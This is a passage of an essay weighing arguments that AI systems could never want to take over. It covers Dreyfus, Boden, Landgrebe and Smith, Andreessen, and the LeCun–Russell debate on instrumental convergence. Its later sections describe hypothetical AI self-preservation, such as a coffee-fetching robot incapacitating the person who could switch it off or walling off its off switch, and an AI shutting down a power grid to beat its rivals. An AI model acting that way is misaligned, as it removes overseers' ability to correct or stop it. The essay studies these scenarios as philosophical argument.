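x − y = 99

Neither equation alone gives x or y, but adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1. This definition is not circular because the factorial of 0 is separately defined as 1.

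So mutual dependence isn't a contradiction, though Dreyfus wrote that "a contradiction develops within the program itself". He could correctly reply that conversations don't come with neat equations, but that makes the problem hard rather than impossible.

Papert replied to the racing example that people miss things too. A bettor who has never heard of the goldenrod allergy will lose his money just as the machine does. If intelligence requires considering every relevant fact, then nobody is intelligent. A machine that only needs ordinary competence can ignore nearly everything, provided that it usually ignores the right things.

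A more modest puzzle remains. People are fairly good at ignoring what doesn't matter, and in 1965 nobody could explain how a machine would learn to do the same. To argue from this that no machine ever could is to rely on a failure to conceive how, as the sceptic does in step 1. But Dreyfus also had some evidence from the record of real programs. Papert thought this evidence was weak, because the experiments were tiny and the computers slow. He distinguished absolute limits on machines from shortages of theory, money and talented people, and complained that Dreyfus treated every difficulty as an absolute limit.

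### What Dreyfus thought was impossible

Dreyfus did not claim that machine intelligence is impossible in principle. In a passage of the 1967 essay that Papert quotes, he says he is "not trying to argue in this paper that no computer could produce intelligent behavior", and that the brain is an information-processing device that produces it. In the 1972 book, he writes that "there is no reason why, in principle, one could not construct an artificial embodied ...", though he adds that its components would have to be sufficiently like ours.

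Even the comparison with alchemy leaves room for success. Dreyfus noted that the alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because they were working at the wrong level. Physicists later did so by changing the nucleus. Dreyfus suggested that researchers might one day build intelligent machines that weren't digital, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

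His negative claims were narrower, and some could be true even if others are false. He made an empirical forecast that programs made of explicit rules would stall. He said that nobody could explain how a machine would come to grasp relevance, which was a fair description of the science at the time. He also said that digital computers couldn't produce most everyday intelligent behaviour, and that significant progress there would require "computers of an entirely different sort". Only this last claim would support a sceptic about takeover by the computers we have now, and the regress alone can't establish it.

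### Chess and Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He reported that in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 35 moves. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost.

The newsletter SIGART reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert wasn't satisfied, and asked whether Dreyfus would say the same of his other claims about what computers "cannot" do if a computer did one of those things tomorrow.

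Later accounts often overstate Dreyfus's claim. In an oral history quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers "will never be any good for chess". *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, but in the 1965 paper he was describing one game. He did not claim to be a strong player either, and *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) points out that he called himself a rank amateur in his 1972 book.

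Dreyfus's sentence was true when he wrote it. But the same paper predicted that digital computers would have only slight success in a class of activities that included chess, and that major progress in that class would have to wait for a different kind of machine. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer, and in 1967 it earned a rating in the low 1500s in tournaments against people, which is respectable for an amateur. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. That was thirty years later than Simon had forecast, but digital computers had not hit the boundary in chess that Dreyfus thought "may be near."

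The result matters less for everyday intelligence than it might seem. Dreyfus had conceded that the objection was "only a practical" one in a finite game like chess, because a machine could in principle work through every possibility. But a machine cannot produce a complete list of the facts that might matter to Maria's dinner by counting out possibilities.

### From rules to neural networks

His forecast about rule-based programs held up much better. Programs with explicit rules did useful work in narrow fields, such as checking orders for computer parts, but tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to overcome this by writing down common sense as a huge collection of statements. It never produced anything like general intelligence, and a larger collection makes it harder to find the few statements relevant to a given problem.

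*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes two rival schools of AI. One treated minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic. The other used neural networks to simulate the interactions of neurons, took learning as its model and relied on statistics. The brothers were more sympathetic to the second school, because a network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules.

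By 1992, when Dreyfus reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he considered the attempt to build general intelligence from symbolic rules a failure. In a new introduction, he argued that neural networks had their own version of the relevance problem. Any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, so a network that has seen cows only in fields may learn to recognise grass instead. Dreyfus thought that a network would have to share our sense of which things are similar to generalise as people do, and that to learn this for itself, it would probably require needs, emotions and a body like ours.

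Some researchers had meanwhile tried to build machines based on the ideas of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who had influenced Dreyfus most. Heidegger held that we deal with most things by using them, not by forming a picture of them in our heads. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting an internal model. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, thought these researchers hadn't followed Heidegger far enough. The robots responded only to features that their designers had chosen, so they couldn't learn that something new had become relevant. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model, in which an animal's experience changes the activity of its whole brain. But he still believed that a machine would need a detailed model of a human body and its needs to have our sense of relevance.

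Dreyfus was confident that events had vindicated him, and *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying around that time, "I figure I won." He had largely won his argument with the researchers he criticised in 1965.

### Unstated context in current systems

A language model of 2025 or 2026 can usually handle Maria's request. If her earlier messages mention the nut allergy and the broken oven, it is likely to suggest a cold meal without nuts, though nobody has written a rule connecting ovens with guests. If she hasn't said how many people are coming, it may ask. Models still overlook things any guest would notice, and sometimes give too much weight to irrelevant details. But they take account of unstated context far more often than Dreyfus's account of digital computers would suggest.

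They do it without the regress or the circle. Most language models calculate, for each word or part of a word, how much weight to give to the other text in view. Training on vast amounts of text has already set the numbers that produce these weights, so the models don't look up a rule to decide what to consider. They repeat the calculation through many layers, adjusting how they represent each word based on the others. No word's meaning has to be settled before the rest, much as neither x nor y has to come first in Papert's equations.

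*What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid's reassessment of Dreyfus, concludes that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts, with computers solving some image and text tasks at human level. Wollowski's *Alchemy and AI* (2024) revisits the four areas of Dreyfus's 1965 paper and judges that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving. That is too generous if it means every kind of translation or recognition, and problem solving has since become a much weaker exception because developers have trained newer models to work through problems at length. Still, it would be hard to argue today that these areas are beyond digital computers.

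A defender of Dreyfus could say that a digital computer running a neural network is only simulating another kind of device, one much closer to what Shannon had in mind. Dreyfus himself accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information. This reply saves his argument about rules but not his forecast. He advised researchers to look beyond digital computers, but the networks that succeeded run on them and are nothing like a detailed simulation of a brain.

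A better defence is that language models get their sense of relevance from us. They learn from text written by people with bodies and needs, and what mattered to those people shaped what they wrote. On this view, a model can tell that a broken oven affects dinner only because many people who need to eat have written about ovens. Much of the ability probably does come from this. But if a machine can acquire our sense of what matters by reading, it doesn't need a body or needs of its own to act on it, at least in situations like those that people have written about.

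The defender can also say that nothing matters to the model itself, so it doesn't really grasp relevance. This moves the argument from what machines can do to what they experience. Papert noticed that people discussing AI often make this move without realising it, though he thought Dreyfus was mainly concerned with what machines can do. Whether machines could take over also depends on what they can do. A sceptic who relies on Dreyfus would therefore have to show that machines will keep failing at unfamiliar physical work and in other situations that people have rarely described, where the sense of relevance that models borrow from human descriptions should run out.

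## The claim that only living things can want

Dreyfus appealed to people's needs to explain how they pick out what is relevant. Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought needs explain why anything matters to people at all. She argued that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them, and robots therefore won't want to take over.

Papert accused Dreyfus of knowing too little about programming. That charge would not fit Boden, who spent her career studying the mind from a computational point of view and helped set up the first academic programme that combined cognitive science with AI.

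### Boden's argument from needs

Boden gave the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in June 2018 and adapted it for the magazine Aeon. *Robot says* begins with a novella by Henry James whose main character learns, too late, that nobody has ever mattered to him. Boden writes that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems.

1. People care about things because they have needs.
2. They adopt goals only in relation to those needs.
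3. Computers have no needs.
4. So computers have no real goals.
5. So robots won't want to take over.

Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, took the first four steps, and she added the fifth in the essay.

For the first step, Boden borrowed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs, which runs from food and safety through love and esteem to personal growth. Her example for the second is a man queuing for rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to test the loaf for ergot poisoning, paint it in a still life, or get into a record book by eating fifty loaves. People invent some of their goals and take many others from their culture, but Boden thought all of them ultimately rest on needs. The blog post *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) reproduces the bread passage along with much of the essay.

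A program, by contrast, doesn't need company or respect to work well. Boden held that only "autonomously existing systems", meaning living organisms, have needs.

She gave two reasons for the fourth step: someone's goals always explain why a computer follows a goal, and the goal doesn't matter to the computer. Losing to Deep Blue devastated Kasparov, but the chess program Stockfish felt no humiliation when another program, AlphaZero, trounced it in 2017.

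People often asked Boden whether robots would take over. The New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her answer that "they certainly won't want to". She also didn't expect robots to be intelligent enough to take over. But in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), she conceded that machines might solve the problems we give them in ways "which don't suit us".

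The first two steps are plausible claims about human psychology. The third is harder to assess. Boden wrote that "it makes no sense to imagine that future AI might have needs", which on its own expresses only a failure to conceive of such an AI. *Three rules for any article on AI* asks why it makes no sense, and suggests that anything that propagates needs things like food and protection, whether or not it wants them.

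The word "need" is ambiguous here. A car needs oil, but only because somebody wants to drive it. If the engine seizes up, that is bad for the driver, not the car. A tree needs water whatever anybody wants. Boden must mean the tree's kind of need, since computers obviously have the car's kind, such as a need for electricity. To defend the third step, she has to explain why a tree can have needs of its own and a computer can't.

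### What an organism has at stake

The best explanation comes from biology and doesn't mention feelings. A computer left unplugged in a cupboard for a year will usually work when someone plugs it in again. A mouse, by contrast, is constantly breaking down, and it survives only by taking in food and using it to rebuild its body. If it stops for long, it dies. So food is good for the mouse and poison is bad for it, and this would be true even if nobody had ever seen a mouse.

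Kant noticed that the parts of an organism serve one another. The heart sends blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. The parts of a clock also work together, but they do it to tell the time for someone else. In *Life as Self-Maintenance*, Wandschneider draws on Kant and Hegel to describe an organism, unlike an automaton, as concerned with its own maintenance and having its own purposes.

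Searle said that people have intrinsic intentionality and thermostats don't, but he declined to argue for it. The biological account gives a reason. A mouse's body temperature matters to the mouse, because the mouse dies if it gets too cold. The temperature on a thermostat's dial matters to the householder, not to the thermostat. On this account, a chess program has nothing comparable at stake either, because it is the same program whether it wins or loses.

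In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë goes further and says that computers don't actually do anything, not even compute. Noë follows the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas, who thought that animals have a world at all because of their irritability. Noë says that something is always bothering people, like a pebble in the shoe, and that without such disturbance there would be no goals.

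Even if all of this is right about organisms, it doesn't follow that only organisms can want things. An oak constantly rebuilds itself, as a mouse does, but few people think oaks want anything. So wanting takes something more than self-maintenance, perhaps a nervous system or feelings, and a critic can ask whether that might be enough on its own. People also want things that have little to do with staying alive, or that conflict with it, as hunger strikers do.

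A defender can reply that the hunger striker learned to care about things over a lifetime of needing them. That is probably true, but it only explains where his wants came from. Boden accepted that people take many of their goals from the surrounding culture, and we still consider a daughter's ambition to be a doctor her own if she got it from her mother. So getting its goals from people doesn't show that a machine has none. The argument therefore depends on Boden's other reason, that the goals don't matter to the machine.

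Recent supporters of the biological view have been more cautious than Boden was. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of it at a Sussex conference in the summer of 2026. According to Ball's *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*, Seth said that living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves, and that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are. Seth was talking about consciousness, not wanting. Ball, who is sympathetic, adds that this doesn't rule out consciousness in non-living matter and should only make us slower to expect it from language models. He also reports a good question from another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, which nobody can answer: which of the countless differences between neurons and silicon matter?

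### Whether engineers could build a machine with needs

Twenty years before her lecture, in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) examined what an artificial living thing would require. She took metabolism to be part of what defines life, and distinguished three senses of "metabolism".

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy to exist, so even software metabolises. The botanist Tom Ray created a virtual world of short programs that copied themselves, competed for computer memory and evolved. Some lost their own copying instructions and used those of other programs, like parasites. Ray regarded the programs as a form of life, and they would cease to exist without electricity.

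In a stronger sense, each individual must have its own store of energy and use it to act. Ray's programs fail this test, but some simple robots pass. In the mid-twentieth century, Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which wandered the floor and stopped now and then to recharge their batteries.

Biologists mean something stronger, that an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body. This takes a complicated set of chemical processes that store energy, release it and remove waste. Elmer and Elsie did not do this, because Walter had built their bodies. Boden concluded that no virtual creature is alive in this sense, and neither were the robots that anyone then had in mind, but she allowed that artificial life made from biochemical materials could be.

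That concession weakens her 2018 claim that needs "can't sensibly be ascribed to artefacts". If engineers made a living cell from scratch, it would be an artefact with needs. A safer claim would have been that no computer or robot of the kinds we now build has needs of its own. This still covers every current AI system, but it is a claim about present technology, and engineers could make it false.

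A machine might not have to be alive to want things. By the biological account, a steel robot that found its own fuel and replaced its own worn parts would have a good deal at stake. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal expects machines to have desires unlike ours, for fuel or repair, according to O'Reilly's *AIs desire*. The writer Ellen Ullman has trouble imagining such a robot's "interior life". Many people share her difficulty in imagining what the robot would feel, but it is easy enough to imagine the robot going to look for fuel.

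*Machine wanting*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, takes a middle position, suggesting that human wanting probably depends on a mechanism within some kind of neural field. It adds that ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants, though there are reasons to think the simulation would work better on a new kind of hardware.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think engineers will never build life or human-level intelligence. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they say the obstacle is mathematical. Rapaport (2023), *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, sets out their reasoning, which is shortened below.

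1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To do that, we would need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So no machine will ever be as intelligent as a person, let alone more so.

A complex system, in their sense, is roughly one whose behaviour depends on its long history and can't be captured by averages. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. They use the same argument against engineered life. To build a machine that could make the molecules it needed to survive, we would have to model all the working parts of an organism, which are complex systems too.

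Landgrebe and Smith claim to have found a contradiction, or something close to one. They compare a machine with human-level intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and to a solution of the halting problem, the problem of finding a general method for telling whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, by showing that it would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith give no proof like Turing's. They repeatedly show that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems and conclude that none ever could. When they consider whether mathematicians might invent something new, they mainly appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted it. Some of the experts on complex systems they cite think that these systems can be understood.

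So the fourth step rests largely on some very able people's failure to conceive of the necessary mathematics. Their ability makes this better evidence than most such failures, but Rapaport notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

The second step is no stronger than the first. Rapaport compares it to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. People get by with imperfect models of the world, and a machine might too. Engineers also build things they can't fully model, including steam engines and computers, which are Landgrebe and Smith's own examples.

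One of their claims already looks wrong. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it was saying, and language models have improved a great deal since. The models still make mistakes in conversation, as people do.

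Rapaport also mentions in passing that a machine might fail to understand a pun and still rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about whether machines can match human intelligence in every area, and a takeover might require much less.

### The charge of a category mistake

Some sceptics think the idea of a computer that wants something is confused, so there is no need to ask what engineers could build. They call it a category mistake, a term the philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced in 1949. Someone makes a category mistake by treating a thing as if it belonged to a type that it doesn't belong to, as in "The number seven is thirsty". In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the university is. He thinks the university is one more building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organised.

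In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor and Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone "a profound category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code, and that it doesn't want anything or have goals "because it's not alive". He thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He discussed the essay on the a16z podcast episode *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which came out again in January 2026.

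On a strict view of category mistakes, a sentence that contains one is nonsense, and so is its denial. "The number seven isn't thirsty" is as meaningless as "the number seven is thirsty." But Andreessen reassures people that AI doesn't want to kill them, and he means this to be true. He could adopt the view of some philosophers that category mistakes are just false. He would then need to show that the claim that AI wants to kill people is false, and calling it a category error doesn't do that.

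His reason is that AI isn't alive, which is true, but the essay doesn't explain why something must be alive to want things. He also writes that people build, own and control AI. They do build and own it, but the argument is about whether they will keep controlling it.

A further problem, which the writer Alan Jacobs raised in notes on the essay, is that a few pages earlier Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love". If he means this figuratively, then people who worry about what AI might want can use "want" figuratively too. They may mean only that a system will have a functional goal and be hard to stop.

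Andreessen complains that people who warn of AI takeover have no testable hypothesis. But if he means it to be true by definition that only living things can want, his own claim is also untestable, because nothing a machine did could count against it.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, makes a more careful charge about understanding. Other critics of AI had said that neural networks make mistakes because they learn statistical patterns and don't grasp causes. Bishop, a computer scientist, thinks the problem is deeper, and that a machine can't understand anything just by computing. He cites Ryle for the idea of a category mistake, but he also relies on other arguments, including Searle's Chinese room. He needs these other arguments because people who think computation can produce understanding won't agree that their view is a category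 mistake.

Bishop also describes genuine understanding partly as the skill of applying knowledge from one domain in another, and says that machines had made almost no progress towards it in seventy years. This claim is testable, and it was more accurate for the machines of 2021 than it is for today's language models, which routinely use what they learned about one subject to answer questions about another.

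Ryle is an odd ally for these sceptics. He introduced the term to attack the idea that the mind is a hidden thing inside the body, and he explained much of our talk about minds by what people do and are disposed to do. Someone who says that a machine behaves just as if it wanted to win, but lacks the inner wanting, sounds closer to the view Ryle was attacking.

### Nonsense, false or merely odd

When a programmer says, "It wants a password," people understand her without supposing that the computer longs for one. People also easily follow stories about robots that want to be free. This doesn't show that such robots are possible, but it suggests that sentences about them are meaningful.

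The charge of nonsense is fair in a narrow sense, because a program is a set of instructions, and instructions don't want anything. But the worry is about machines that run programs. A machine is at least the right sort of thing to ask about, since it is a physical object that can affect other objects.

Relying on what sounds odd would be a mistake. Rapaport notes that "a machine can think" once seemed self-contradictory because people practically defined machines as things that don't think. A commenter on the blog post *Meh bots* (2018), which discusses Boden's lecture, quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether machines can think was like asking whether submarines can swim. We don't usually say that submarines swim, but, as the commenter added, a submarine can still sink your boat.

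Boden seems to have thought that sentences like "the program wants to win" are literally false but sometimes useful as metaphors. According to *Machines with a Point of View*, Hilary Putnam's London Review of Books review of Boden's 1981 book, she denied even then that computers could have intentional states, except metaphorically.

Other readers of *Meh bots* argued about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that goes back to its charger when its battery runs low. One thought this was exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that one might as well say that a rock rolling down a hill wants to get to the bottom. But the Roomba has a functional goal that the rock lacks, because a Roomba that bumps into a chair tries another way round, while a rock stops at the first ledge.

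Most people use "want" to mean that getting something matters to whoever wants it. By that standard, the claim that a Roomba wants to recharge is probably false. This helps the sceptic less than if the claim were nonsense, because what is false of a Roomba might be true of some later machine.

### From "no felt need" to "no goal"

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, since a destroyed system can't achieve its goals. Boden objected that he begged the question by assuming that AI systems can have goals they care about, as people do. *Three rules for any article on AI* replies that Boden also begged the question, by assuming that AI systems can't have such goals.

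Boden has the stronger argument if a goal has to be something one cares about. She wrote that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", and she was probably right. If so, they aren't goals in her sense, but the computer may still behave just as it would if they were. Omohundro's reasoning seems to require only a system that has a functional goal and can work out what would get in its way.

*Meh bots* accepts that no current computer has anything like human motives but finds two gaps in Boden's case. The first is that she doesn't explain what makes human motives special. If the answer is that computers aren't social, one can ask why they couldn't be, since they already talk to people and to one another. If the answer is how hunger feels, that feeling either helps to cause what people do or it doesn't. If it does, it is part of nature, and a machine might in principle have it. If it doesn't,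 it is hard to see how it could motivate anyone. Boden might reply that only living tissue can produce the feeling, but that raises Mitchell's question again.

The other gap is that a machine may do harm without caring about anything. The post describes a hypothetical self-driving car that achieves its goal of avoiding collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. Boden had conceded something similar in her interview.

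One commenter on the post defended her conclusion on practical grounds. He argued that machines will have only the motives we give them, so they will have no reason to get around the goals we set. They may do things we didn't foresee, but programmers have always dealt with that by testing. Another commenter answered with the example of an AI that is told to trade shares on the news faster than its rivals, and decides to shut down the power grid they use. This AI is pursuing its goal, not trying to get around it, but by a method that nobody thought to forbid. Testing would help only if the testers had thought of something like it.

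A more interesting defence is that caring affects how an animal behaves. The digger wasp drags its prey to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out for the prey. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it may do this over and over. One might think that an animal that cared about feeding its young would notice it was making no progress. If machines can't care, perhaps they will always get stuck like the wasp, and then they won't be much of a threat.

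The commenter who brought up the wasp drew the opposite conclusion. He took caring to be the ability to weigh all one's goals against one another. Engineers want machines that can do this, so he expected them to build machines that care. Those who mean something more by caring, such as a feeling that goes with the weighing, would have to show that a machine couldn't do the weighing without it.

*Big Bots Don't Cry* (2025), a post on a computational complexity blog, grants that much of what the brain does is computation, including reasoning and learning. But it holds that agency and desires also depend on something else, which it calls a "soul" for want of a better name, and that computational explanations of such things don't capture the "intuitive notion" of them. This argument comes closer to a plain argument from inconceivability than anything in Boden, and it doesn't rest on metabolism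 or needs.

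## The claim that AI would have no reason to dominate

Unlike Boden's argument, Yann LeCun's does not fail if a machine can have goals of its own, because he expects machines to pursue the goals we give them and to become more intelligent than people. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies only that they will try to take over.

### The case from evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out their case in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It has five steps.

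1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to reach a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. Animals have a survival instinct, and some have a drive to dominate, because these helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems didn't evolve, so they lack these drives unless someone builds them in.
4. Nobody will build them in.
5. So AI systems won't decide to take over.

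Zador and LeCun support the second step with examples of intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. But males of both species fight over mates, and Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

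LeCun has repeated the argument since. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports a social media post in which he predicted that people would remain on top even after machines surpassed them in every domain, because people want to dominate and machines won't. He compared future AI to a brilliant member of staff who doesn't want to be in charge. At a conference in India in February 2026, he said that people want domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want it "only" if "we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that scientists will still be the boss of AI systems that do scientific research.

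The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation because the one highly intelligent species we know happens to be the product of a competitive process. He joked that women are already an example of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer.

The second step is an empirical claim, and the animals are fair evidence for it. Male and female elephants presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so if mainly the males fight for dominance, intelligence isn't what makes them fight. The remark about clever people is less useful because people differ far less in intelligence from one another than from orangutans. The cleverest person in a company may not run it, but people largely decide what happens to orangutans.

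The third step is also partly empirical, and it leaves out the effect of training data. Much of the human writing that language models learn from is about rivalry and power, and a model might copy the behaviour it describes without anyone intending it to, just as it picks up our sense of what is relevant to a dinner.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. Zador and LeCun ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer, "It wouldn't." But they have ruled out only one motive, an inherited drive. To conclude that an AI would have no motive, they need to rule out every other motive, and the article doesn't mention any others, so their argument about evolution becomes an argument from inconceivability.

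The claim that AI would have no reason to dominate overlooks that one group can harm another without wanting to dominate it. For example, people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they want to sell palm oil and the orangutans live where they want to plant. The planters feel no urge to dominate orangutans, and most of them probably never think about orangutans.

### Instrumental reasons for control

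Stephen Omohundro, whose argument Boden rejected, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both hold that a machine, like the planters, could seek control as a means to something else. A system is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means.

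Bostrom agrees with the first step of LeCun's argument, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He thinks an intelligent system could have almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, and he too warns against assuming that machines will have human motives. He and LeCun disagree about whether a machine without a drive to dominate would still have reason to seek control.

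One sceptical reply is that "goal" means something different for machines. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* contrasts the fixed drives that evolved creatures have in every context with the narrow, short-sighted targets of digital systems. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* similarly argues that a properly designed AI has conditional goals under outside control. This is a reasonable description of a program that sorts photographs, but it fits less well as developers give agents longer tasks with less supervision. Even a short-lived goal can give an agent a reason to avoid interruption while the goal lasts.

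LeCun's plans for AI make the question more pressing. He thinks that language models are a dead end, and that a better system would have a model of the world, take a target state from its user, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches it. If gaining control of something helps to reach the target, the search may produce a plan that includes this, unless the objective rules it out. LeCun says such systems will be more controllable than language models. He seems to mean that their designers can write these exclusions into the objective.

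### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the 2019 article on Facebook, and several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can first press a button that incapacitates the person. Russell said that the robot's best policy is to press the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

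Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 0.99. If it presses the button, its expected value is 1. Pressing has the higher expected value however small the chance of being switched off, as long as that chance isn't zero and pressing has no downside for the robot.

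LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way to add more later. He also thought that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

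The point about safeguards is strong. If the designers subtract 0.05 for pressing the button, the robot expects only 0.95 from pressing it, so it leaves the person alone. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would be dangerous but nobody would build.

But the designers have to know what to penalise. Zador objected that killing people is a poor way for a robot to make sure it can fetch coffee, and that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable barrier round its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's robot would escape human control without incurring a penalty for harming people.

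LeCun's other answers are less convincing. A machine's need to protect itself may end with its task, but a task such as running a company's investments doesn't end. Specialised machines also don't always win. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a specialised chess program, and learned Go and shogi by the same method, although critics complained that the conditions of the chess match favoured AlphaZero. And a mechanism for changing a machine's objective works only if the machine lets people use it, and whether it would is part of the dispute.

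LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. He asked why, if this were wrong, solitary animals like orangutans don't try to dominate others. But an orangutan has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, and it can't plan a campaign to do so. Instrumental goals are often very strong in people, who can plan. Most commuters, for example, catch the same early train every day because it gets them to work.

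On safeguards, Russell replied that people already build powerful systems with bad objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example also supports LeCun, since Facebook noticed and changed the objective. But it doesn't show what would happen with a system that had both a reason and the ability to prevent the change.

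Pinker has a different argument against the idea that an AI would have bad objectives, which is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. That is probably true, but Pinker also says that being intelligent isn't the same as wanting something. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand what people want without having it as a goal.

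Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. By this stage LeCun had moved from arguing that a machine would have no motive to dominate to predicting that engineers would foresee the motive and remove it, a prediction that evidence can support or undermine.

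Alex Turner, who was then working on the mathematics of the question, found the whole exchange confused. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written under the name TurnTrout, he complained that nobody had asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what we know about the environment and the goals a system might have.

### One outcome against three

A small example shows how one might estimate that probability. An agent has to go left or right. If it goes left, it gets outcome A. If it goes right, it can then choose B, C or D. We don't know the agent's goal, so we assume that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it most wants. Going left is best only if the agent most wants A, so going right is best for three of the four possible goals.

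Suppose an agent wants one of four outcomes, and that going left leads to A while going right lets it choose between B, C and D. The agent goes right because the outcome it wants is more likely to be there, not because it values having a choice. If A is being switched off, and B, C and D are things it can do while still running, the agent will avoid being switched off for three of the four goals, even if it has no instinct for survival.

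Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) generalise this example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe an agent's situation. A Markov decision process specifies a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises reward over time.

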